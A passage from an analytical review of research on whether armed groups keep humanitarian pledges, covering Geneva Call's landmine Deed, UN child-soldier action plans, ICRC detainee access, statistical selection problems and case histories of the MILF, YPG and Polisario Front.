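| Had already signed | 56 | 2 | 3.6% |
| Had not signed | 126 | 11 | 8.7% |

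(The manuscript prints 6.8% for the second share, which does not match its counts.) The difference is in the direction the signing game predicts, since a group in that game gains nothing by signing after its government. But the numbers are so small that the difference could easily be chance. If the 13 signatures had been spread evenly over the 182 pairings, 4 would have fallen in the first row and 9 in the second, and the actual figures differ from that by two groups.

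A fuller count of signatories shows a similar pattern. By 2009, 41 groups in ten countries had signed the Deed, 36 of them when their government had not joined the treaty. Most of the 41 are missing from the pairings, largely because small groups and splinter factions did not meet the battle-death threshold. Seventeen of the 36 were in Somalia, so Geneva Call's success there explains much of the imbalance. Governments joined the treaty in about 8% of the cases where an armed group had already signed the Deed and about 3% of those where none had, but the 8% figure is based on three governments.

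Larger groups signed the Deed more often. In Gleditsch and colleagues' simpler model of signing, a group with twice as many troops as another had roughly twice the odds of signing. Groups with at least moderate control of territory signed less often, but this result was statistically significant only when the model estimated signing and mine use together, to allow for unmeasured causes that the two might share.

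Territory seems to make armed groups slightly more likely to pledge in general but less likely to commit to a mine ban, so both predictions about its effect may be right. Neither result is firm enough to settle the question, but together they give reason not to treat willingness to pledge as a single trait.

### Governments as gatekeepers

A government can influence whether the armed group it is fighting signs a pledge. The Free Aceh Movement in Indonesia declined to sign the landmine Deed because the Indonesian government would not allow verification missions. According to Konaev and Fazal, the movement feared that without them it could not disprove false accusations of cheating. Turkey has also refused Geneva Call access, although one group there signed anyway. When a group has not signed, the reason may therefore be its government's refusal to allow access rather than its own unwillingness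 to commit.

Between 2000 and 2015, about a dozen armed groups signed a UN action plan on child soldiers, and about 100 others did not. In *When do rebels sign agreements with the United Nations?*, Jo and Yi (2023) explain the difference largely by the UN's access to the groups. They argue that signing requires two conditions. First, the government must be insecure, with a history of coups or frequent changes of power, because such governments need international help and let the UN talk to their enemies. Secure governments prefer to deal with those enemies themselves. Second, the group must be "modulated", meaning its politics have become more moderate, usually through years of holding territory among civilians or after peace talks.

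They find that these conditions in combination systematically explain where action plans occur. With only about a dozen signatories, though, a few different decisions could have changed the pattern. The process is also slow. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front in the Philippines took more than two years of talks to sign, and did so six years after the UN first listed it for violations.

### Missing pledges and silent groups

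An archive of public documents cannot include promises that groups kept secret, made only by word of mouth or failed to preserve. Jo and Yi note that UN action plans are often confidential. Jo and colleagues think the gaps in "Their Words" are random across armed groups, because Geneva Call works in about 35 countries and tries to contact every group in them. They concede that landmine pledges may be overrepresented because Geneva Call specialised in landmines.

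However, the pledges missing from the archive are probably not a random sample, because governments can keep Geneva Call out and most of the archived documents arose from contact with outsiders. Suppose that groups with and without foreign non-state support both have a 10% chance of pledging each year. If Geneva Call finds every pledge by groups with such support but only 40% of pledges by groups without it, researchers will see rates of 10% and 4%, the same gap that Jo and colleagues report. There is no evidence that Geneva Call misses pledges on that scale, but the archive alone cannot rule it out. The finding that groups with foreign non-state support pledge more is therefore less certain than its statistical significance suggests.

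The absence of a pledge is also hard to interpret. In a separate dataset of 266 armed groups between 1989 and 2012, Jo and Niehaus found that only 4 of 56 Islamist groups had made a pledge. Of the 35 groups they classed as jihadist, only the Taliban had. Jo and Niehaus suggest that some of these groups made no pledge because they reject rules they regard as Western, whereas weak and obscure groups may lack the means to make themselves heard. The dataset codes both kinds of group as 0, yet a humanitarian organisation could reasonably hope to persuade only the second.

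Even a complete archive of pledges would not show whether groups kept them. Geneva Call's *Disclaimer* states that publishing a document does not mean the group has carried it out, and that Geneva Call monitors only its own Deeds of Commitment. Nine documents in the archive come from the Revolutionary United Front in Sierra Leone, including a code of conduct and a statement on releasing prisoners and civilians. The group also committed massacres, so measuring commitment by counting documents would rank it above many groups that committed none.

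## What statistical studies show about behaviour after a pledge

To test whether pledges change conduct, researchers need records of what armed groups promised and what they did, and few datasets contain both. The most direct test is the landmine study by Gleditsch and colleagues, which compares mine use by groups that signed Geneva Call's Deed with mine use by groups that did not. Most other statistical work examines which groups show restraint, whether or not they promised it. That work is still relevant because it helps to identify selection effects.

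### The landmine Deed and mine use

Each observation covers one government and one armed group in a single year between 2000 and 2009. A group stays in the data during years with little fighting if it remains politically active and keeps an armed wing. The full dataset has 666 observations, but the model of armed groups' mine use includes only 266 of them, and the model of governments' mine use includes 310.

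Data on mine use come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a research institute whose conflict database records whether each side used landmines or improvised explosive devices in a given year. Gleditsch and colleagues used two models to estimate the effect of signing. For armed groups, the simple model compares signatories with non-signatories, holding constant the group's size, its control of territory, whether the conflict was active and whether the government had joined the Ottawa Treaty. The joint model also accounts for who signs, to remove the selection effect.

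| Who signed, and whose mine use | Simple model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| Armed group signed the Deed, group's mine use | 0.042 (0.305) | −1.015 (0.466) |
| Government joined the treaty, group's mine use | 0.507 (0.138) | 0.804 (0.343) |
| Government joined the treaty, government's mine use | −0.647 (0.230) | −0.547 (0.440) |
| Armed group signed the Deed, government's mine use | 0.283 (0.327) | −0.185 (0.436) |

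A negative number means less mine use. The number in brackets is the standard error, which measures uncertainty. Researchers usually treat an estimate as different from zero if it is at least about twice the size of its standard error. By that standard, the simple model shows no clear effect of the Deed on armed groups, while the joint model shows a reduction in mine use.

These are probit coefficients, so the change in probability depends on the group's starting point. If a group has a 50% chance of using mines in a given year, signing the Deed would change that to about 52% in the simple model and about 16% in the joint model. A group that started at 80% would fall to about 43% in the joint model. The joint estimate is imprecise. For the group that started at 50%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 46%, so the Deed may have almost ended mine use or barely reduced it.

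### How correcting for selection can reveal an effect

Selection can also hide the effect of a useful pledge. Suppose that 60 armed groups rely heavily on mines and 40 do not. Without a pledge, 80% of the heavy users and 20% of the others would lay mines in a given year. Twenty of the heavy users then sign a ban, which lowers their rate from 80% to 50%. The average rate among the 80 groups that did not sign is also 50%, so comparing signatories with non-signatories would show no effect.

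Ten of the 20 signatories now lay mines. Half of the 80 groups that did not sign also lay mines (32 of the 40 remaining heavy users and 8 of the 40 others). The raw comparison therefore shows no effect, although the ban has stopped six groups from laying mines.

Geneva Call mainly approaches groups that have used mines, which could produce this pattern. Gleditsch and colleagues describe these groups as hard cases and expect them to bias the results against finding an effect. The simple model cannot correct for this because it does not include whether a group had used mines before.

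The joint model accounts for such unmeasured differences indirectly. It estimates three equations together, for whether the government joins the treaty, whether the group signs the Deed and whether the group uses mines. Some groups sign even though their measured traits make signing unlikely. If those groups also tend to use more mines than their traits predict, the model estimates that signatories were more inclined to use mines to begin with and that the Deed held their mine use down.

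The estimates point in that direction. The correlation between a group's unexplained tendency to sign and its unexplained tendency to use mines is about 0.77, after conversion from the scale printed in the manuscript. But its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.97. If the true correlation were zero, the simple model would be roughly right and there would be no sign that the Deed worked. The truth could also lie in between, since a fall from 50% to 38% in a group's chance of using mines is within the confidence intervals of both models.

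The joint model also needs a factor that influences signing but does not directly influence mine use. Without one, it can separate the effect of signing from that of an unmeasured trait only by relying on assumptions about the shape of the statistical distributions. Gleditsch and colleagues use several such factors, including whether the government is a democracy, whether it had used mines itself, and whether the group had already signed by the previous year.

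Two of these variables are open to doubt. Groups were more likely to sign if their government had used mines, but a group facing mines may also lay its own in response, which would make the model understate the Deed's effect. Using the previous year's signature is a bigger problem. No group withdrew from the Deed, so a group that had signed by one year was still a signatory the next, and any unmeasured reason for originally signing affects its status in both years. It is hard to tell which way that would bias the estimate.

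Gleditsch and colleagues repeated the analysis without Somalia, and again with only the groups that Geneva Call had contacted. They also recalculated the standard errors to account for some countries having several groups. The main results held, apart from occasional deviations when the samples were very small. These checks make it less likely that one country drives the result, but they do not test the assumptions about selection.

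### Governments and the Mine Ban Treaty

In the simple model, governments that had joined the Ottawa Treaty used mines less. Gleditsch and colleagues report that this effect disappears in the joint model because governments that did not use mines were more likely to join. Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, *Influencing Armed Nonstate Actors to Comply with Humanitarian Norms*, concludes that signing had no independent effect on governments.

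That conclusion is too strong, because the results leave the treaty's effect on governments uncertain and do not show that it had none. The estimate hardly changed, moving from −0.647 in the simple model to −0.547 in the joint model. For a government with a 50% chance of using mines, the first implies a fall to 26% and the second a fall to 29%. But the standard error almost doubled, so the estimate is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The simple model had already adjusted for governments' earlier mine use, and in the joint model there was almost no correlation between the unexplained parts of governments' signing and mine use.

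In the joint model, the estimated effect of signing is −1.015 for armed groups and −0.547 for governments. The difference is about one standard error, which is too small to show that pledges restrain armed groups more than treaties restrain governments.

A government's signature may also affect its opponent. In both models, armed groups used mines more when the government they were fighting had joined the treaty. On the joint estimates, a group with a 50% chance of using mines would have a 79% chance if only the government signed. If both signed, the chance would be 42%, and most of the Deed's apparent benefit would be lost. This may be because mines are more useful against an army that has given them up. Alternatively, governments may join the treaty when they face groups that use many mines, in which case the result is a selection effect that the joint model failed to remove.

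### Weak points in the landmine data

The data contain only 13 pairings in which the armed group signed the Deed. There is also less evidence than the 266 observations suggest, because the same group can appear in several years. If a group signs, gives up mines and goes six years without them, those six years are closer to one piece of evidence than to six.

The measure of mine use is also broader than the Deed, because it includes bombs that fighters set off by remote control, which the Deed does not ban. Suppose ten groups used both mines and remote-controlled bombs before signing, and afterwards all ten gave up mines but six kept using the bombs. Every group would have kept its pledge, but six would still be recorded as using prohibited weapons. This error makes the Deed look less effective than it was. The measure also misses partial compliance because it is a simple yes or no, so a group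 that laid one mine in a year counts the same as a group that laid a thousand.

Timing could bias the result in the other direction. Groups used mines more when a conflict was active, and were less likely to sign the Deed then. The model adjusts for this, but it counts a conflict as active at 25 battle deaths a year, so a war that has declined from 2,000 deaths a year to 30 still counts as active. If groups tend to sign as a war winds down, their mine use might have fallen anyway, and the model would attribute that decline to the Deed.

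The landmine data cannot show what happens when a group wants to leave. No government or armed group had withdrawn from its commitment by 2009, so the estimates combine the effect of signing with the effect of remaining a signatory. A group that had lost interest in its pledge might keep its name on the Deed and quietly lay mines again, and the data would record the mine use but not the loss of interest.

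The study offers less support than Gleditsch and colleagues suggest for the idea that groups comply when they give up little by doing so. Their argument about defending territory implies that groups controlling territory should use more mines, and that large groups, which depend on mines less, should use fewer. The estimates show the opposite in both cases, although the manuscript describes them as having the expected signs.

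A group can also give up mines without signing a Deed. Geneva Call had tried since 2006 to persuade the FARC in Colombia to sign one, without success, but the FARC began removing mines in 2015 as part of the peace process. Peace Science Digest takes the landmine study as evidence against the idea that armed groups understand only force. The FARC's decision is also evidence against that idea, but it shows too that a peace process can achieve what a pledge is meant to achieve.

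### Does the form of the pledge matter?

The landmine study examines one kind of pledge. In *Why Rebels Comply*, a 2022 conference paper, Timbs and Kreutzer compare agreements with governments, unilateral statements and groups' internal rules. They find that internal rules reduce civilian deaths the most, and suggest this is because such rules apply directly to how soldiers behave in battle. The abstract does not give the size of the difference.

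If the finding is right, it is some evidence against the view that publicity makes pledges work, because internal rules are often the least public of the three forms and a group risks little abroad by breaking them. The finding fits better with the argument that restraint depends on commanders and discipline.

It may also reflect selection. A group needs a working chain of command to write rules, distribute them and punish offenders, and a group with one might kill fewer civilians even without written rules. The result also depends on which outcome is measured. A group could fully keep a promise to renounce mines or child soldiers without killing fewer civilians, whereas a code on conduct in battle addresses such killing directly. Timbs and Kreutzer also test whether commitments that mention women's concerns affect sexual violence, an outcome closer to what was promised.

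*Reforming Rebels* (2019) examines whether UN action plans on child soldiers can change armed groups' behaviour without the use of force, but there are only about a dozen signatories to study. If 8 of 12 signatories stopped recruiting children, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 90%. If 40% of similar groups stopped without signing, researchers could not be confident that the plans had made a difference.

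Statistical evidence from 1989 to 2010 suggests that child soldiers can increase an armed group's fighting capacity, although access to weapons and resources appears to matter more. A group that signs an action plan and stops recruiting children may therefore give up more than one that destroys mines it no longer uses.

### Which groups let the Red Cross see their prisoners

Studies of restraint in general cover more groups than studies of pledges. Jo and Thomson (2013), in *Legitimacy and Compliance with International Law*, examined whether governments and armed groups allowed the ICRC to visit their detainees. Their data come from the ICRC's annual reports and cover 103 civil conflicts between 1991 and 2006. Access is a useful test because it lets outsiders see how a group treats people it could otherwise mistreat in secret.

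Jo and Thomson found that armed groups were more likely to grant access if they had a legal political wing, relied on domestic support, controlled territory or received support through transnational networks. They interpret these traits as signs that a group seeks legitimacy. Governments were more likely to grant access if they were democracies or relied on foreign aid.

The results for armed groups depend partly on how gaps in the ICRC's reports are interpreted. The ICRC may have asked for access and failed to get it, or it may never have reached the group. Jo and Thomson treated missing records as an absence of visits. They also tried to account for why records were missing, using factors such as mountainous terrain and the intensity of the fighting.

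Counting unreported groups as refusing access can greatly change a study's result. Suppose that 50 groups have transnational support and 50 do not. The reports cover 40 of the supported groups, 20 of which grant access, and 10 of the unsupported groups, 5 of which do. Half of the reported groups of each kind grant access. If every unreported group counts as refusing, the shares become 40% and 10%, and support looks like a strong predictor of access.

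When Jo and Thomson used only the available records, the result for transnational support disappeared and the result for territorial control became weak. The result for a legal political wing remained significant in every version of the analysis, which makes it the safest of their findings. They prefer the full analysis because records are not missing at random. Strong groups, for example, are much more likely to appear in them. That is a good reason not to rely on the available records alone, but it does not show that a missing record usually meant refusal.

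Most of the traits in the data also stay the same from year to year, so Jo and Thomson are mainly comparing different groups, not following one group as it changes. A group with a political wing may grant access to detainees because it wants votes and recognition. Another possibility is that its founders wanted both a party and decent treatment of prisoners. In that case, helping another group set up a party would not necessarily change how that group treats detainees.

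Jo and Thomson found little evidence of reciprocity. One side was not clearly more likely to grant the ICRC access to detainees when the other side did so in the same year or had done so the year before. They call this a very rough test, and access is only one aspect of how a group treats prisoners. A commander could treat captured soldiers well for reasons of reciprocity, yet still refuse visits. Jo and Thomson note that the ELN and the FARC in Colombia allowed the ICRC access to detainees only once between 1991 and 2006.

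### Killing civilians and recruiting children

In *Compliant Rebels*, Jo extends this approach to groups active between 1989 and 2009 and looks at the killing of civilians and child soldiers as well as access to detainees. The overall conclusion supports the legitimacy argument. For the killing of civilians, Jo tests it against explanations based on command structure, military strength, territorial control, reciprocity and easily looted resources.

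Compliance is much more common on some subjects than on others. Jo estimates that about 60 of 300 armed groups were still using child soldiers, so about four in five were not. Far fewer had opened their detention centres to the ICRC. The book puts the share at 30%, but its note gives 47 of 251 groups, or 19%.

A group that follows one rule may still break others. Jo distinguishes groups that comply on every subject from partial compliers, such as the Karen National Union in Myanmar. Researchers who measure only mine use or only child recruitment can therefore mistake a partial complier for a generally restrained group. A group might also pledge to follow only the rules it finds easiest to keep. On child soldiers, Jo separates groups that complied throughout from those that switched to compliance. Only a switch can be credited to a pledge, and only if it came after the pledge was made.

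Fazal expects secessionists' need for recognition to improve their conduct as well as to encourage pledges. Lasley and Thyne (2015), in *Secession, Legitimacy and the Use of Child Soldiers*, found that secessionist groups were less likely than others to recruit children. The evidence that secessionists make more pledges is weaker, and Jo and colleagues did not find that they do. A group that wants recognition may behave well without making a formal promise.

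Other differences between groups predate the war. *Between Selective and Indiscriminate Human Rights Violations*, a preprint with data from 1990 to 2018, compares groups that grew out of political parties or civil society with groups that grew out of violent organisations. It argues that the first kind inherit local knowledge and ties to communities, which give them more to lose from broad attacks on civilians. They tend to choose their targets more selectively, but may still harm civilians.

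If a party background also makes a group more willing to sign pledges, its good conduct after signing may result more from its origins than from its pledge. The landmine study did not measure origins, so its joint model could account for them only through the unexplained correlation between signing and mine use. A background that encouraged both signing and restraint would tend to make that correlation negative, but it was positive in the estimates. Origins may still matter for promises about civilians, because community ties are more relevant to how a group treats civilians than to whether it uses a weapon.

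### Sponsors and rewards

In *External Rebel Sponsorship and Civilian Abuse*, Salehyan, Siroky and Wood (2014) argue that a group funded by a foreign state depends less on local people and so has less reason to win their support through restraint. They expect the harm to be smaller if the sponsor is a democracy or has a strong human rights lobby, because such sponsors care more about abuses, and greater if there are several sponsors, because no single state can control the group. They analysed deliberate violence against civilians and found strong evidence that a sponsor's characteristics influence how a group behaves.

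The number of sponsors matters because it changes the penalty for breaking a promise. If a group receives 100 units of support from one state, that state can threaten to withdraw all of it. If four states provide 25 units each, a sponsor acting alone can threaten to withdraw only a quarter of the total, and the other three may make up the loss. However, democracies may choose to support groups that already treat civilians well, which would make the democracies' influence look greater than it is.

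Restraint can also benefit armed groups. Stanton (2020), in *Rebel Groups, International Humanitarian Law, and Civil War Outcomes*, argues that since the Cold War, groups that do not target civilians have used humanitarian law to appeal to Western governments and international organisations for diplomatic support. The appeal works best when a group can contrast its restraint with the government's abuses. Stanton finds that restrained groups facing abusive governments are more likely to obtain both diplomatic support and a favourable war outcome. Stanton also tests these results in several other ways, including by separating different forms of violence against civilians.

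This suggests that the value of restraint depends partly on how the enemy behaves. A group fighting a brutal government can gain a lot by behaving better than its opponent. If the government then improves its conduct, the contrast shrinks and the group may receive less diplomatic support for the same behaviour. A pledge made to win that support could then become less attractive.

Success may also make restraint easier, since a group that expects to win or already has foreign supporters may feel less pressure to attack civilians. Stanton's evidence on diplomatic support makes it more plausible that restraint contributes to success, because it tests a step between the two. But the reward is for restraint, which a group can show without making a pledge. Neither Stanton's study nor the landmine study isolates what a group loses when it breaks a public promise, although theories of reputation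 and legitimacy depend heavily on that loss.

### Predictors of restraint

The table rates each finding by how well it stands up to other ways of analysing the data and by how directly it concerns pledges.

| Predictor | What researchers found | Studies | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing the landmine Deed | Less mine use by armed groups | Gleditsch and colleagues | Tentative: the effect appears only in the joint model, and few groups signed |
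| Government in the Mine Ban Treaty | More mine use by the opposing group | Gleditsch and colleagues | Moderate: both models agree, but the cause is unclear |
| Internal rules | Fewer civilian deaths than with other pledges | Timbs and Kreutzer | Tentative: disciplined groups may be more likely to write rules |
| Legal political wing | More ICRC access to detainees | Jo and Thomson | Fairly firm as a correlation: it holds under both treatments of missing records |
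| Control of territory | More ICRC access and less mine use | Jo and Thomson; Gleditsch and colleagues | Weak to moderate: the access result weakens with available records only |
| Transnational support | More ICRC access to detainees | Jo and Thomson | Weak: it disappears with available records only |
| Restraint by the other side | No clear effect on ICRC access | Jo and Thomson | Weak: the test was very rough |
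| Wanting a separate state | Less recruitment of children | Lasley and Thyne | Moderate for conduct, but not evidence about pledges |
| Origins in a party or civil society | More selective violence against civilians | *Between Selective and Indiscriminate Human Rights Violations* | Tentative: selective violence is not the same as restraint |
| Type of foreign sponsor | Less abuse with democratic sponsors than with others | Salehyan, Siroky and Wood | Moderate: sponsors may choose restrained groups |
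| Restraint against an abusive government | More diplomatic support and better war outcomes | Stanton | Moderate: success may also make restraint easier |

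## What monitoring records and case histories show about how long pledges last

The statistical studies of the landmine Deed end in 2009 and show little about how long a pledge lasts. Monitoring records and case histories are more useful for that question because they follow one group through offensives, ceasefires and splits. Their main weakness is that most of the records come from Geneva Call, which persuades armed groups to sign and then judges whether they have kept their pledges.

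### The text of the landmine Deed

The landmine Deed has ten clauses, which Geneva Call publishes in full. Clause 1 bans any device that explodes because of "the presence, proximity or contact of a person", whoever made it. This includes a homemade bomb with a pressure plate and an anti-vehicle mine that a person's weight can trigger. A group may still use bombs that its fighters detonate by remote control. Signatories may not use, develop, make, acquire, store or transfer banned devices "under any circumstances", and they must destroy the ones they have.

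Clause 2 commits the group to help with mine clearance, assistance to victims and similar work. Clause 3 allows Geneva Call and its partner organisations to inspect all areas where mines may be present. Clause 4 requires the group's leaders to issue orders to their fighters, train them and punish those who disobey. The group accepts in clause 7 that Geneva Call may publicise its violations. Clause 5 describes the ban as one step towards respect for humanitarian norms in general, which gives Geneva Call a basis for raising other subjects later.

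The Deed has no expiry date and no procedure for withdrawal, whereas states can leave the Ottawa Treaty. According to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly review by the international campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland were withdrawing and cited threats to their existence. Ukraine was trying to suspend the treaty while at war, which the treaty does not allow. On paper, an armed group has fewer ways out than a state, although it can still break its promise in secret.

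The Deed also sets no deadline for destroying stockpiles, whereas the treaty gives states four years. The Polisario Front could therefore take thirteen years to destroy its mines without breaking its promise.

### Self-reports, outside information and field missions

*Monitoring armed non-state actor compliance with humanitarian norms* (Bongard and Somer, 2011) describes how Geneva Call checks on signatories. Both authors worked for Geneva Call, and their figures run to February 2012.

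| Monitoring of the landmine Deed | Armed groups |
|---|---|
| Had signed | 41 |
| Had since dissolved, given up fighting or joined a government | 19 |
| Had reported on their own compliance | 38 |
| Had received a visit from Geneva Call | 29 |
| Had to answer allegations | 6 |
| Had conclusively broken the ban | 1 |

Since 2004 Geneva Call has given signatories a standard reporting form, modelled on the one states use under the Ottawa Treaty. Signatories use it to report on possible violations, enforcement, mine clearance, and the number and types of mines they have stockpiled. The three signatories that never reported had dissolved soon after signing. Some groups sent detailed reports and others very little, and Geneva Call had trouble getting exact stockpile figures from some. States have a similar record. All but one of 156 had filed a first report under the treaty, but in any given year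 only 54% to 79% filed the required update.

Geneva Call compares these reports with information from governments, journalists, demining organisations and researchers for Landmine Monitor. Most allegations start with one of these sources, and each has its problems. A government at war with a group has a motive to accuse it. Local journalists often can't tell how a device was triggered, which determines whether the Deed bans it. Demining organisations sometimes keep quiet to protect their informants or their own access.

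Field missions are the main check. Most are routine visits to watch mines being destroyed or to train fighters, and they do not always include an inspection of weapons stores. If an allegation is serious and outside information does not settle it, Geneva Call can send a verification mission without further permission from the group, which consented to inspections when it signed. Geneva Call had sent three of these missions. Under the Ottawa Treaty, a majority of member states has to vote for a fact-finding mission, and they had never sent one, despite credible allegations against several states.

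One of these went to Puntland in Somalia, which had signed the Deed in 2002. In November 2006, UN experts monitoring the arms embargo on Somalia reported that Puntland had received 180 anti-personnel mines and 340 mines of unspecified type from Ethiopia. Puntland was then preparing to fight the Islamic Courts Union, which controlled most of the south and centre of the country. Puntland and Ethiopia denied the transfer, and the experts did not answer Geneva Call's request for details. In July 2007 Geneva Call inspected weapons stores in several of the camps the experts had named. It found twelve anti-vehicle mines and the 48 anti-personnel mines that Puntland had declared in 2004, and concluded that there was no evidence of a violation.

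The inspectors arrived eight months after the allegation, which was enough time to move a few hundred mines. However, nobody had reported Puntland using mines in the fighting of late 2006. British demining specialists helped destroy the 48 declared mines in 2008 and later destroyed another 460. Bongard and Somer do not explain where the 460 came from. If Puntland's forces already had them in 2004, that year's declaration covered less than a tenth of the stockpile.

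### What one proven violation is worth

The number of signatories grew from 34 in 2007 (Geneva Call, 2007) to 46 in November 2014 (Geneva Call, 2014). By then they had destroyed more than 20,000 anti-personnel mines. The Polisario alone destroyed about 10,500 more by January 2019, so the total has probably reached about 30,000.

Bongard and Somer name only the Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) in the Philippines as a proven violator. Geneva Call again reported a single exception in 2014. The count of one violator among 46 signatories includes only violations that Geneva Call could prove, so the actual number may be higher.

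Governments were the main obstacle to verification. Of the twelve signatories that Geneva Call had not visited by 2012, seven had dissolved soon after signing, and governments had refused access to the other five. No signatory had ever refused a visit. Fighting kept inspectors out of southern Somalia several times. Bongard and Somer also concede that Geneva Call often lacked the money and staff for systematic, "let alone prompt", follow-up and had limited expertise in fact-finding.

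Suppose that five of the 41 signatories had secretly laid mines and that Geneva Call had a one in four chance of proving each case. It would then prove at most one violation about 63% of the time. With ten secret violators, the chance would still be 24%. A record of one proven case is therefore compatible with several unproven ones.

Some violations are also easier to detect than others. Bongard and Somer expect new mine use to be hard to hide, because victims, journalists and aid workers notice explosions. A small stockpile or a workshop that makes pressure plates is much easier to conceal. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that few signatories laid mines on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they gave up all their mines.

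Geneva Call also depends on goodwill. Signatories let it in partly because they trust it, so it could lose access to others if it denounced one of them. It treats public denunciation as a last resort, even though publicity is the only penalty in the Deed. At a meeting of signatories in 2014, participants discussed new allegations of mine use or transfer against two groups. The published summary names neither of them, nor the one group that had broken the ban, because the meeting was held under a rule of anonymity. Detection in these cases may still lead a group to correct itself, but an audience that doesn't know the group's name can't withdraw its support, so the group suffers little of the reputational loss on which several theories of compliance depend.

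Close checks still seem scarce. Geneva Call's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records contact with 186 armed groups and authorities that year, nine comprehensive reviews of existing commitments, and eight confidential sessions to give groups feedback on their compliance. Nine reviews is a small number, even though many of the 186 had signed nothing that Geneva Call could review. Groups also made 15 new written commitments, at least eight of them unilateral declarations in South Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The subjects included famine, humanitarian access and the environment.

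### UN monitoring of violations against children

The United Nations monitors violations against children whether or not the armed group agrees. The Security Council set up this system in 2005. Aid organisations can contribute information, but UN staff must verify it before it goes into a report. Under the rules as Bongard and Somer described them in 2012, the Secretary-General publishes a yearly list of armed forces and groups that recruit or use children, show a pattern of killing or maiming them, or commit sexual violence against them.

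A listed group can get off the list only by negotiating an action plan with the UN and carrying it out by agreed dates. The government has to consent to those negotiations. If it refuses, the group apparently stays on the list indefinitely, even if it has released every child in its ranks. This weakens the incentive the list is supposed to create.

The UN publishes a list of violators every year, a penalty that Geneva Call often avoids imposing. But the action plans are confidential, so outsiders can see that a group is still on the list, though they often cannot tell which promises it has failed to keep.

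### The MILF and two other Philippine groups

The MILF signed the landmine Deed in 2000, as fighting intensified in its war for self-rule in the southern Philippines. It had used mines to defend its camps, and some commanders saw no need to sign. But its leader, Murad Ebrahim, argued in an interview reprinted by Hickey and Schladt that the group's own people would suffer if it kept using mines.

Allegations of mine use followed almost immediately. When Geneva Call sent a team in April 2002, the Philippine government cited security and did not let the team's foreign experts travel to the relevant places. The MILF admitted that its fighters had used bombs set off by pulling a string. It believed that the Deed allowed this, since a fighter controlled the explosion. The team disagreed, because a passer-by could also pull the string. The MILF promised to stop and, according to Geneva Call's *Communiqué*,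 reaffirmed its commitment that year with a statement on exactly what the ban covered.

This appears to be the violation that Bongard and Somer count as proven, since a later mission could not establish who was responsible for the mines it found. The violation arose at least partly from a misunderstanding of the text, and the MILF corrected it after talking to the monitors. A count of violations would give it the same weight as a deliberate return to mine warfare.

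The MILF's pledge faced a harder test in 2008, when the Supreme Court ruled the group's negotiated agreement with the government unconstitutional and fighting resumed. The agreement would have given the MILF control of more than 700 areas. There had been only a few isolated allegations of landmine use in the previous five years, but between August and October 2008 Philippine media carried a series of reports that MILF forces were using landmines, most of them based on claims by the army and police. The MILF answered each allegation, denying some of the incidents and arguing that the weapons in others were legal under the Deed.

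Geneva Call's inspectors reached the area in November 2009, more than a year later, after both sides had suspended military operations. They asked whether anyone had used anti-personnel mines, whether the MILF was responsible, and whether its commanders knew or should have known. They found that someone had used mines in two incidents and probably in a third. Several armed groups operated in the area, and the team could not prove that the MILF had laid any of the mines. It thought forces associated with the MILF were probably involved in one incident. Eric David, a Belgian law professor on the team, knew of no earlier fact-finding mission that both a government and an armed group had approved and assisted. The delay damaged the inquiry, and Geneva Call's president asked for faster approvals to protect the quality of evidence.

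The MILF then wrote the mine ban into its internal rules as General Order No. 3 and publicized it among its fighters with Geneva Call's help. It made peace with the government in 2014. Geneva Call's *Twenty years later the Moro Islamic Liberation Front reaffirms its commitment* (2022) describes an April 2022 ceremony where the MILF renewed the pledge, 20 years after the 2002 text. The Philippines is not among the 13 countries where ICBL-CMC recorded mine use by armed groups between mid-2024 and October 2025.

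The Moro Islamic Liberation Front (MILF) took until 2017 to complete its 2009 UN action plan on child recruitment, after releasing more than 1,800 children. The UN then removed it from the list of groups that recruit children. The Bangsamoro Islamic Freedom Fighters and the communist New People's Army remained on the list.

The BIFF had broken away from the MILF. Its founder, Ameril Umbra Kato, led MILF units in the 2008 fighting and left because he rejected the terms that the MILF was negotiating. In a March 2016 statement that Hickey and Schladt reprint, two anti-landmine organisations condemned the BIFF for using victim-activated bombs in Maguindanao province and urged it to follow the MILF's example. The two groups fought in the same region, and the most obvious difference between them is that the MILF had a peace process to protect, while the BIFF had rejected it.

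The New People's Army belongs to a movement that signed a human rights and humanitarian agreement with the government in 1998. That agreement leaves investigations to a joint committee of the two sides, which can open one only if both agree, so either party can block an inquiry into its own conduct. The MILF gave up that power when it signed the Deed, which led to the 2002 and 2009 missions.

### Kurdish forces in Syria

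In July 2014 the People's Protection Units (YPG), the main Kurdish force in Syria, signed Geneva Call's Deed on children. The deed requires signatories not to recruit children, to keep them out of combat, and to release those already in their ranks. The YPG released 149 children that year. Geneva Call describes this as the first demobilisation of children to result from its work. Some returned to their families, and most joined education centres run by the local administration.

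The YPG's promise not to recruit children became harder to keep within weeks. In September 2014 the Islamic State group attacked the Kurdish town of Kobani, and the YPG needed more fighters for a war that went on for years. It continued to recruit children. In 2019 the Syrian Democratic Forces, the wider alliance that the YPG led, was on the UN's list of parties that recruit children and signed an action plan to stop. UN reports recorded further child recruitment by the alliance in later years. The second promise may have made it easier to negotiate children's release, but it was needed because the first had not been enough.

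The Deed on children is harder to keep than the landmine Deed, even for a willing leadership. A group can destroy its mines once, in front of witnesses, and then needs time and materials to replace them. But every new volunteer gives a local commander another chance to break a promise about children. Signatories told Geneva Call in 2014 that they had trouble establishing recruits' ages and did not know what to do with orphans who wanted to join when no child protection agency was nearby. One group had moved its 16- to 18-year-olds from military service to separate camps, where they received a basic education, but a commander who ran short of fighters could easily bring them back.

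The monitoring was also less certain than it looked. Geneva Call's summary of the 2014 meeting lists signatories' compliance with the ban on recruiting and using children as an achievement, but also records allegations of new recruitment or continued use against two of the 13 groups that had signed. Both statements can be true if nobody had yet proved the allegations, but then the reported compliance means only that Geneva Call had no proof of a violation.

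### The Polisario Front after 2020

In November 2020, Moroccan troops moved into a buffer zone to clear a blocked road, and the Polisario declared the 1991 ceasefire over. The Polisario had destroyed its last stockpiled mines less than two years earlier, and it was now at war for the first time since signing the Deed in 2005.

So far the pledge appears to have held. Landmine Monitor's 2022 profile, published after the fighting resumed, found no substantiated allegation of mine use. Western Sahara is also absent from ICBL-CMC's list of places where armed groups used mines in 2024 and 2025. Access to the area is poor, so an isolated violation could have gone unnoticed.

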